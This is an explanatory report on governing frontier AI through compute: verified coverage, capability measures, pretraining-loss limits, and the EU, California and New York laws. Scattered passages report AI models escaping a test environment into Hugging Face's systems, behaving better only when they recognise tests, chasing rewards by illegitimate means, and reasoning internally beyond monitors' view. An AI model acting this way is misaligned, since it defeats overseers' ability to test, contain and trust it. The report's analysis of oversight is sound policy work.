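# Verified coverage of frontier AI compute, and how partial coverage affects developers left outside

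## What it means for AI compute to be covered and verified

AI compute is the processing power that developers use to train, test and run artificial intelligence models. It comes from specialised chips, most of them designed by Nvidia, Google or Amazon, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its day, takes so much of this hardware that lawmakers and researchers treat compute as a means of governing AI development. A law might require developers to report training runs above a given size, a treaty might limit those runs, and a voluntary accord might reserve part of each company's chips for safety research.

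A regime for AI compute, whether law, treaty or voluntary commitment, restrains only the compute it covers, and other parties can rely on it only as far as someone outside the company can check what the chips are doing. A developer can accept a rule that exempts half of its chips, or accept duties on every chip but refuse outside inspection. Once the units are clear, the share of relevant compute that is both covered and open to outside checks can be calculated.

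### How to count compute

One can count compute as a stock of chips or as an amount of work done. The unit of work is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second and a training run's size in total FLOP.

Chips differ greatly in speed, so simply counting them is misleading. The usual remedy is to convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. The research group Epoch AI, in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), divides a chip's specified number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. By this measure, Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, equals about 0.66 of an H100, and Nvidia's newer GB200 equals about 2.5. Real workloads run well below these specified speeds.

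The stock and the work are linked by time and by utilisation, the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice:

operations performed = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this relation to estimate what training runs cost. They assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold quoted in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025). An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that Denain and Wu assume for most training. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 11 million chip-hours, or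 about 47 days on ten thousand chips and under five days on a hundred thousand. A developer's chip count can therefore be used to estimate how quickly it could cross the threshold, but checking whether it has done so requires a record of how the chips were used.

Compute is one of several yardsticks. Others include test scores and pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model compresses text. Kaplan (2026) considers pretraining loss as a basis for limits in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

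### What developers do with it

Developers use compute for research and development, which includes training new models, and for inference, which means running finished models, mostly to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's split between the two in 2025 at roughly half and half. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, leaned further towards research in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports a compute bill of $8.95 billion from the company's stock-market filing. At most 27% of that went to serving customers, and an estimated 66% or more went to training, research and internal use.

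AI companies use most of their research compute for work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Before a final run, a company tests ideas at various scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3% over roughly the following year. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed, because experiments tend to leave chips idle for longer. Even so, a regime that applied only to final training runs would not have covered most of OpenAI's research compute.

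Whoever adds up the compute under a regime also has to decide whether to count each chip under its owner or its user. Otherwise, they may count the same chip twice or miss it entirely. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind receives an allocation from its parent company, which also rents chips to competitors.

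### Why chips are easier to regulate than ideas

A frontier model also depends on data and algorithms, and a regulator could in principle try to control those. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, gives five reasons for starting with compute:

- Frontier AI cannot do without it. The amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.
- Large clusters of chips are physical installations, which makes them easier to detect than a dataset or a piece of code.
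- A supplier can withhold a chip. Nobody can withhold an algorithm once it has spread.
- Inspectors can measure it, for example in operations per second or in memory.
- Few companies make the hardware. A single firm, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

According to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss just made the case for export controls*, Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors in July 2026 that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model, but Huawei could give him only 16,000. In the same period, American officials were complaining that Chinese companies had "distilled" American models by training their own systems on the outputs of Claude and ChatGPT. The chip shortage held DeepSeek back in a way that barriers around model outputs had not held back Chinese developers generally.

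Restrictions can only partly keep a developer from getting compute, though. US official Michael Kratsios said that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had been trained on Nvidia chips that its developer either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. Limiting chips also doesn't stop people from learning to use them better. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project considers a rule that would require a company to devote all its compute to outside customers, and concedes that staff would still find ways to run existing models more efficiently.

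### Three shares that are easy to confuse

The *participation share* is the frontier compute held by developers who are party to a regime or subject to it, divided by the world's total. If developers with 70% of the world's frontier compute join an agreement, the participation share is 70%, whatever the agreement requires of them.

The *covered share* is the part of the total to which the regime's duties apply. It is usually smaller than the total because rules have thresholds and exemptions. For example, a participant might have duties for large training runs but not for small experiments or military work.

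*Verified coverage* is smaller still, because it counts only covered compute whose use an outside party can credibly confirm. The UN board defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another, and says explicitly that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. A company's declaration may well be true, but it doesn't count toward verified coverage until someone else can test it.

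A short formula ties the three together:

verified coverage = Σ(w × c × v) ÷ Σw

Here w is a developer's compute, c is the fraction of it in scope, and v is the fraction of the in-scope compute whose use outsiders can confirm. The sums run over all developers, including those outside the regime, for whom c is zero. Without v, the formula gives the covered share.

This is a working measure for this report and has no official standing. We found no published index of verified coverage. The closest official measure is the OECD's *AI Compute*, which counts cloud providers' regional hubs and sorts economies by the public cloud AI compute available in each. It does not track which rules apply to that compute or who can check how it is used.

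Suppose the world has 100 units of relevant compute and participants hold 70 of them. If the regime's duties apply to 90% of those 70, then 63 units are covered. If auditors can confirm the use of 80% of the covered units, then 50.4 are verified, compared with the 70 that participants hold.

| Where the compute sits | Units |
|---|---|
| Participants: in scope and confirmed | 50.4 |
| Participants: in scope, unconfirmed | 12.6 |
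| Participants: out of scope | 7.0 |
| Developers outside the regime | 30.0 |

An agreement whose participants hold 70% of frontier AI compute verifies only about half of the total. Of the 49.6 units left unconfirmed, 19.6, or about two-fifths, belong to participants. Perfect auditing of existing members would add 12.6 units of verified coverage. Each unit of compute recruited on the same terms adds only 0.72 units (0.9 × 0.8), so matching that gain through recruitment would mean bringing in 17.5 units, more than half of the 30 now outside.

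The 12.6 units in the second row and the 30 units outside coverage are both unconfirmed, but only the owners of the 12.6 units have obligations, which they may be meeting. Someone worried about a rival racing ahead will therefore care more about the 30 units outside.

Verified coverage also depends on how compute is divided among the participants. Suppose one developer has 60 of the participants' 70 units and another has 10, and both have 90% of their compute in scope. If auditors can see everything at the large developer and nothing at the small one, verified coverage is 54%. If the access is reversed, it is 9%, even though auditors still have full access to one of the two companies.

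The denominator should be doubted as much as the numerator. Some chips may be dark compute, meaning that the verifiers do not know of their existence or use. If the toy case has ten uncounted units, the true total is 110 and verified coverage drops from 50.4% to 45.8%. The choice of which compute counts as relevant can change the result further. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced developers had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A regime that bound and verified all five completely would therefore cover 100% of their compute but less than 50% of the world's.

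### Why the question became practical in 2026

Until recently, a calculation like this mainly interested researchers. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a short open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. They added that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing here means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given capability.

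An early version of the page listed 1,171 signatories, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August. The signatories came from nearly a dozen firms, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. The timing helped the letter get attention, because a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

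The signatories wanted the option to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that checking is central to this because a company that slows down alone falls behind less cautious rivals. The labs therefore want a neutral party that can confirm a slowdown is happening and hold everyone to the same rules. Not all the signatories were confident that this can work. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

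Senior individuals signed the letter, but it placed no duties on their employers, so it created no participation share. The companies' own responses varied. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea of pacing in statements to CNN (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*), while Meta declined to comment. Google told Bloomberg only that it was committed to developing AI safely.

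The AI Futures Project soon suggested that the US government require frontier companies to spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research done in the open, with auditors inside the companies to check. In the formula, such a rule puts nearly all of a company's compute in scope, so its usefulness depends on v. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues were unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, but they listed verification technology among seven areas in which the United States should prepare. In September, Anthropic proposed compute allocation as a public measurement in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and said that it planned to embed outside evaluators to monitor such figures.

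Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way for outsiders to confirm how a company allocates its compute. Each company would log every workload in chip-hours, weight the different chips, separate capabilities research from everything else, and publish the totals. An error or deception at any step would lower v. They argue that this basic method would not be reliable against companies with a strong motive to cheat, but that further auditing could keep the error to around 6%.

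The value of v also depends on which outsider is judging. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sensitive internal data for a study of how fast its research was moving. The company then redacted much of the published report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, but thought the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The study was about the speed of research rather than the use of chips, but an audit of compute could run into the same difficulty. METR might be able to set v close to one for its own purposes, but a rival company or foreign government that saw only the redacted report would have to decide how far to trust METR.

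## Choosing what to count: chips, training runs, research compute or capability

The formula for verified coverage gives each developer a weight, w, for its compute. That weight could be the chips a developer holds, the operations in its largest training run or the computing time its researchers use. Lawmakers could instead measure capability, using test scores or pretraining loss. A developer may dominate on one measure and be minor on another, and some measures are much easier to fake.

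### The stock of chips

A chip count measures what a developer could train or run with all of its hardware. Outsiders can estimate it without the company's help, using chip sales, cloud contracts and data centres' power use. The same count works for every developer, whatever its training methods.

A chip count leaves out how the developer uses the chips. A thousand chips used to answer customers' questions count the same as a thousand used to train a new model. This is partly reasonable, because the owner could move chips from one job to the other. But a developer can also double its research effort without changing its chip count.

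Chip shares exaggerate differences in capability, too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that each step up in capability multiplies the compute needed. Suppose each step takes four times as much as the one before. A developer with a quarter of the leader's chips would then be one step behind, and one with a sixteenth would be two steps behind. A regime that left out the smaller developer would miss very little of the chip stock, but it would also miss a model only two steps behind the frontier.

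The most obvious way to evade a chip count is to hide chips, by smuggling them or renting them abroad through another company. The conversion into H100-equivalents creates a smaller loophole. It uses rated speed, so a developer could favour chips that do more in practice than their rating suggests.

### Operations in a training run

A rule about training runs, like the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, counts the operations used to train one model. The developer knows the planned size of a run before starting it, so a law can impose duties in advance. A cloud provider can roughly check the figure against the chip-hours it billed. If the developer owns its hardware, there may be no such outside record.

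The size of a training run has become a weaker guide to capability. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) found that the frontier AI laws being prepared or revised in the United States, the EU, the UK and China largely rested on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI. But companies were turning to "reasoning", in which a finished model does more computation on each question before answering, and a threshold on training operations does not count that work. Caputo also saw growing evidence that pretraining was reaching its limits, which now looks wrong because OpenAI's pretraining improved sharply in 2026. The doubt about thresholds still seems justified, since most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ training operations, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes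 Claude's Loss Curve*.

A developer can also stay under a threshold by how it reports its compute. It might pretrain a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, spend another 4 × 10²⁴ on later training and declare the two stages as separate projects, each below the EU's threshold. Or it might use a large model to generate training data for a small one and leave the large model's compute out of the small one's reported total. Lawmakers can require developers to add all the stages together, but a regulator would still depend on the company's records to find them.

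To correct for better methods, researchers use *effective compute*. They pick a reference method and ask how many operations it would need to match the new model's performance:

effective compute = operations performed × efficiency gain over the reference method

Suppose a 2024 training recipe needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations to reach a result that a 2026 recipe reaches with 5 × 10²⁵. The newer recipe is four times as efficient, so the 2026 run has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁶. A rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ would cover this run only if it counted effective compute rather than raw operations. Because efficiency gains compound, a fixed threshold in raw operations misses stronger models every year.

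"Performance" has no single meaning. One can compare recipes by pretraining loss or by test results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) uses test results, and its estimates of efficiency gains are higher than earlier ones, though broadly consistent with them. The two approaches could give very different answers for a model that owes most of its ability to later training. Usually only the developer knows the recipe well enough to run the comparison, and a developer that wanted a low figure could make its gain look small by choosing a strong reference method.

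### Compute spent on capabilities research

Proposals for pacing often target the compute used to make AI more capable, including experiments that a limit on final training runs leaves out. This target is close to what pacing is supposed to slow, but it is hard to define because one experiment can make a model both safer and more useful.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, set three tests for a definition. Cutting the compute it covers should substantially slow AI progress, it should still work when companies relabel or rearrange their projects to escape it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does would pass all three tests, but it would not protect safety research or outsiders' access to models. They therefore propose exemptions, and suggest dropping those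 for narrow safety work and narrow product development if they prove too hard to judge.

When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. They also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. That is reasonable for an accounting rule, though a small experiment can still produce an idea that makes every later run more efficient.

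Outsiders can see very little of a company's research compute unless the company gives them access. Anthropic reported that 6% of its compute for AI research and development went to safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Anthropic chose the week and decided which work counted as safety. If an auditor rejected half of what it had labelled as safety work, the safety share would drop from 6% to 3%, while the share for everything else would rise only from 94% to 97%. A labelling dispute of this size could decide whether a company meets a minimum for safety research, but it would barely affect compliance with a cap on everything else.

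### Scores on a capability index

A regime could measure what models can do instead of counting inputs, but no single test stays useful for long. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, an exam published in 2020. GPT-3, the best language model at the time, scored 43.9%, and by 2023 GPT-4 had scored 86.4%. Scores can't go much above 93% because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, and AI companies have stopped reporting their MMLU results.

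The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gets around this by combining many tests into one scale, on which Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* compares models over time. At its launch it drew on nearly 40 benchmarks. The method, item response theory, also lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

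Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a is 0.1, a model ten points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one thirty points above should score 95%. Beyond that the score hardly rises, so an easy benchmark is a poor measure of a strong model's capability.

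Epoch AI estimates the models' capabilities and the tests' difficulties together from overlapping results. If one test has results for models X and Y, and another has results for Y and Z, then Y's results link X to Z even though X and Z have no test in common.

Epoch AI set the ECI scale arbitrarily, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A ten-point gap should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale, but the zero point is also arbitrary, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the same reason, ECI scores cannot serve as w in the coverage formula. A regime that counts capability has to count the models or developers above some threshold, or measure the gap between the best model inside the regime and the best one outside it.

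An index has the advantage of picking up gains from any source. The top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A count of pretraining operations could have missed much of that difference.

The index is less precise than a legal threshold would need. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 133 to 138, a spread equal to about four months of progress at the recent rate. Scores also change when new results are added, even for models whose own results have not changed. A specialised model can score low despite being very strong in its field, which would be a serious gap if the field were hacking or virology.

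Anyone with access to a model can test it, but companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to the *Epoch AI* page on Hugo Bowne-Anderson's website.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only their best results or train specifically for the benchmarks, and it runs its own tests partly for that reason. This safeguard is meant for developers that want high scores. Under a capability limit they would want low ones, so an auditor would have to check that a developer had not trained its model to fail or tested it with poor instructions.

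High scores may also be misleading. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much weaker performance on real work. If so, an index can still rank models correctly while overstating how close they are to automating research.

### Pretraining loss and the argument over common limits

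In a November 2026 OpenAI post, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss to set shared limits on development.

He reports it as log-perplexity. A model reads text that was not in its training data and, at each step, assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The measure averages how badly it did:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to each correct token)

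N is the number of tokens, and lower scores are better. OpenAI tests on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models score below 0.8. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric average probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 40% for GPT-4 and more than about 45% for recent models.

Pachocki associates these small steps with large changes in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. A model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, without knowing what they will be. Developers would therefore agree on a limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring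 AI. His example is a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

The next limit could arrive quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older rate and about five months at the newer one. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation.

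He concedes that perplexity has four weaknesses as a measure. Developers use different test and training data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It leaves out progress after pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity. And nobody knows the lowest achievable score, because some text is inherently unpredictable. Near that floor, a small drop in perplexity could reflect a big improvement in the model.

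Comparison between companies may be the easiest of these problems to fix. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman as saying that Microsoft had run its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission, and got 0.819. The comparison worked because both companies split text into tokens in the same way. For companies that don't, Suleyman suggested reporting bits per byte, which measures compression per unit of text instead of per token. Suppose two models both compress text to 0.3 bits per byte, but one uses three-byte tokens and the other uses four-byte tokens. Their losses per token would be 0.9 and 1.2 bits, so the model with longer tokens would wrongly look worse.

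A developer who has seen a shared test set can train on it or on similar text, so an auditor would do better to keep the set private and run the test inside each company. Otherwise outsiders have to rely on what developers publish, and OpenAI admits that publishing gives competitors a clearer view of its position.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December 2026 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and criticising loss as the basis for a limit. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool, because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His objection is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Faisal gives his main examples, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the ECI:

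| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit anywhere between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also differ in capability, scoring 130, 133 and 140 despite nearly equal losses. Anthropic is not a neutral source for the index, but Epoch AI's public scores for o1 and o3, about 143 and 147, are close to Kaplan's. Kaplan concludes that loss sets a rough lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

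Kaplan also worries about how companies would respond to a limit. They could change the measured result by altering how they set up training or format the test, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises his argument. Or they could pretrain smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores by illegitimate means. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* relays some suggestive evidence from Anthropic's automated tests, in which misalignment scores fell as the pretrained models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that the stronger models are also better at recognising tests, so they may only look better behaved. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend the time under a limit finding better ways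 to train and might then make a large jump when it lifted.

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than it first appears. Pachocki had already said that perplexity doesn't capture reasoning, and he wanted limits based on other measurements as well. Kaplan's examples are decisive against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki didn't quite propose that. Kaplan accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning internally without writing it down. That makes them harder to monitor and is a good reason to watch pretraining in particular.

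They still disagree about where dangerous capability comes from. Pachocki thinks pretraining creates it and later training mainly draws it out. OpenAI's own figures only partly support this. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time, except for GPT-4.5, came from later training. Since GPT-5.3, pretraining has been improving quickly again. A limit on loss would have done little to slow the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, but it could severely constrain the models companies are building now.

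Kaplan would rather combine several measures: a capability score after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants auditors inside the companies, since outsiders cannot test unreleased models. Combined measures would be harder to game than a single number, but agreeing on them would take longer. A score taken after training also comes too late to prevent that training, though it can still delay the model's use.

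### How the choice of unit changes coverage

The following invented world has six developers. "Frontier" here means a best model within ten points of the leader's.

| Developer | Share of world's chips | Best capability score | At the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 172 | yes |
| B | 12% | 170 | yes |
| C | 8% | 166 | yes |
| D | 5% | 165 | yes |
| E | 35% | 158 | no |
| F | 25% | 149 | no |

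If A, B and C sign an agreement that applies to all their compute, it covers 35% of the chips and three of the four frontier developers. If D, E and F sign instead, it covers 65% of the chips but only one frontier developer. E might be a cloud company that rents out most of its hardware, or a social media company that uses it to recommend videos.

The capability figure depends heavily on the margin used to define the frontier. With a five-point margin, only A and B are at the frontier, and the agreement between A, B and C covers both. With a fifteen-point margin, the frontier also includes E, and the same agreement covers three of the five frontier developers.

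Measuring the gap to the best outsider avoids this problem. If A, B and C participate, the best outsider is D, seven points behind the leader, or about six months at the recent pace of the index. This gap is realistic, since ChinaTalk puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones. If D, E and F participate instead, the best outsider is seven points ahead of the best participant.

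Capability coverage can also change faster than chip coverage. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models dominated the top of the ECI for a while after reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic has since taken the lead. An agreement that included only one of those companies could have gained or lost the leading model without any change in membership. E's chips matter for a similar reason, because E is fourteen points behind today but has the hardware to catch up if it learns better methods.

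### Matching the unit to the rule

Chips are the best unit for export controls and for agreements between rival states, where a verifier may have to work without the other side's cooperation. Operations per training run suit a duty to notify or register, because the developer can calculate them before the run begins. Legislators should let the regulator use estimates of effective compute to revise the threshold as methods improve.

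A rule that aims to slow research should count research compute, if auditors have access inside the company and the definition errs towards counting too much. Conditions on releasing a model or using it internally are better tied to capability scores and tests for specific dangers. Pretraining loss is most useful as an advance limit on a company's next model, set relative to its earlier models and paired with a capability test after training.

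For verified coverage, chips or chip-hours are the practical choice for w, since they add up across developers and have a true zero. Any published share should be accompanied by the capability gap to the best uncovered developer. In the invented world, an agreement that covers 35% of chips, with the best outsider six months behind, is much stronger than one that covers 65%, with the best outsider six months ahead.

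## Reading a regime's scope: which developers and models it reaches

The text of a regime determines whose compute counts as covered. News reports tend to pick out one number, such as 10²⁶ operations or $500 million in revenue, but a developer is in scope only if it meets every condition in the definitions. Six questions settle most cases:

- Where does the developer, the model or the customer have to be?
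- How much compute must a model have used, and which stages of work count towards the total?
- How much revenue or spending must the company have?
- Which models or users are exempt? Possible exemptions include military systems, academic research and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.
- Do duties begin before training, during internal use or at release?
- Must the developer join, and can it leave?

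One narrow criterion can exclude a model that a regime's other criteria would cover. For example, a law with a very low compute threshold still does not cover a powerful model if the duties it imposes begin at release and the company keeps the model for its own staff.

### The European Union

Under Article 2, the EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, even if the company is based elsewhere, such as in the United States or China. It exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, as well as research and testing before a model reaches the market.

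Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, so this one duty can begin during training. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. An open licence exempts a provider from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk.

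Some well-known open-weight models are under the threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. The Commission would have to designate such models individually to bring them into the stricter tier.

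Companies can sign the Act's voluntary Code of Practice to show how they meet their duties. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta declined, and no leading Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act, so Meta's refusal did not reduce the covered share, although it may have made Meta's compliance harder to judge.

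### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has a threshold ten times higher. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model.

How much a developer must do then depends on revenue. All frontier developers must publish basic facts about a new frontier model when they release it, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. A frontier developer counts as "large" if its corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments at each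 release, and send the state a confidential summary of risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.

The revenue test includes affiliates, so a research lab inside a rich company can't avoid it by having no sales of its own. But a start-up with no sales would be in the lighter tier, even if it had raised billions of dollars from investors and trained the largest model in the world.

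SB 53 adds the compute used in the original training run to the compute used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. If a developer pretrains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and spends another 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies, even if the developer declares the stages as separate projects. The definition doesn't mention compute used to generate training data with another model, so a developer could argue that this compute doesn't count.

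New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. Its amended text, in a bill from the New York State Senate (2026), uses California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. The main difference for developers is that New York gives them 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days.

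Under the original version of RAISE, a frontier model also had to have cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Lawmakers dropped that condition, but they also dropped coverage of distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model. Distillation can transfer much of a large model's ability with a small fraction of the compute, so a threshold on operations is especially likely to miss distilled models.

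Neither state's definitions depend on a developer's nationality. A Chinese company that offered Californians a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would meet the definition, though the state might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets there. Both laws put duties only on developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts them with SB 1047, a failed California bill that would have put duties on compute providers and auditors too. The duties on compute providers would have helped with verification by adding cloud billing records as evidence.

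### Frontier models below the threshold

According to IT之家, Kaplan said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year fall below the two states' threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, many of them far below it.

In early 2025, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a post that Willison reproduced. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, although the earlier trend would have put it at about 10²⁷ FLOP. Transformer attributes this break from the trend partly to a shortage of chips and partly to more efficient ways of turning compute into performance. Either can keep a frontier model under a legal threshold even if its developer is not trying to evade the law.

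How much this matters depends on whether a law attaches its duties to the developer or to the model. Nearly all the SB 53 duties described above are tied to "frontier models", although the law appears to regulate developers. Suppose a company has trained one model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and four newer ones with 6 × 10²⁵ each. The first model makes the company a frontier developer, and its risk framework must cover that model. It can release the other four without a transparency report. If one of those four causes a serious incident, the law encourages but does not require the company to report it. A company that had trained only the four smaller models would not be a frontier developer, however high its revenue. The amended RAISE Act uses the same definitions and would treat both companies much as SB 53 does.

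Anthropic may resemble the first company. Kaplan said "most" models, so some may be above the threshold, and one is enough. Anthropic has also written a compliance framework for SB 53, though Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this document is separate from the policy the company really follows. Anthropic can also apply its own policy to smaller models, and the major developers test their models before release. But a company can drop these practices without violating SB 53 where the law doesn't apply.

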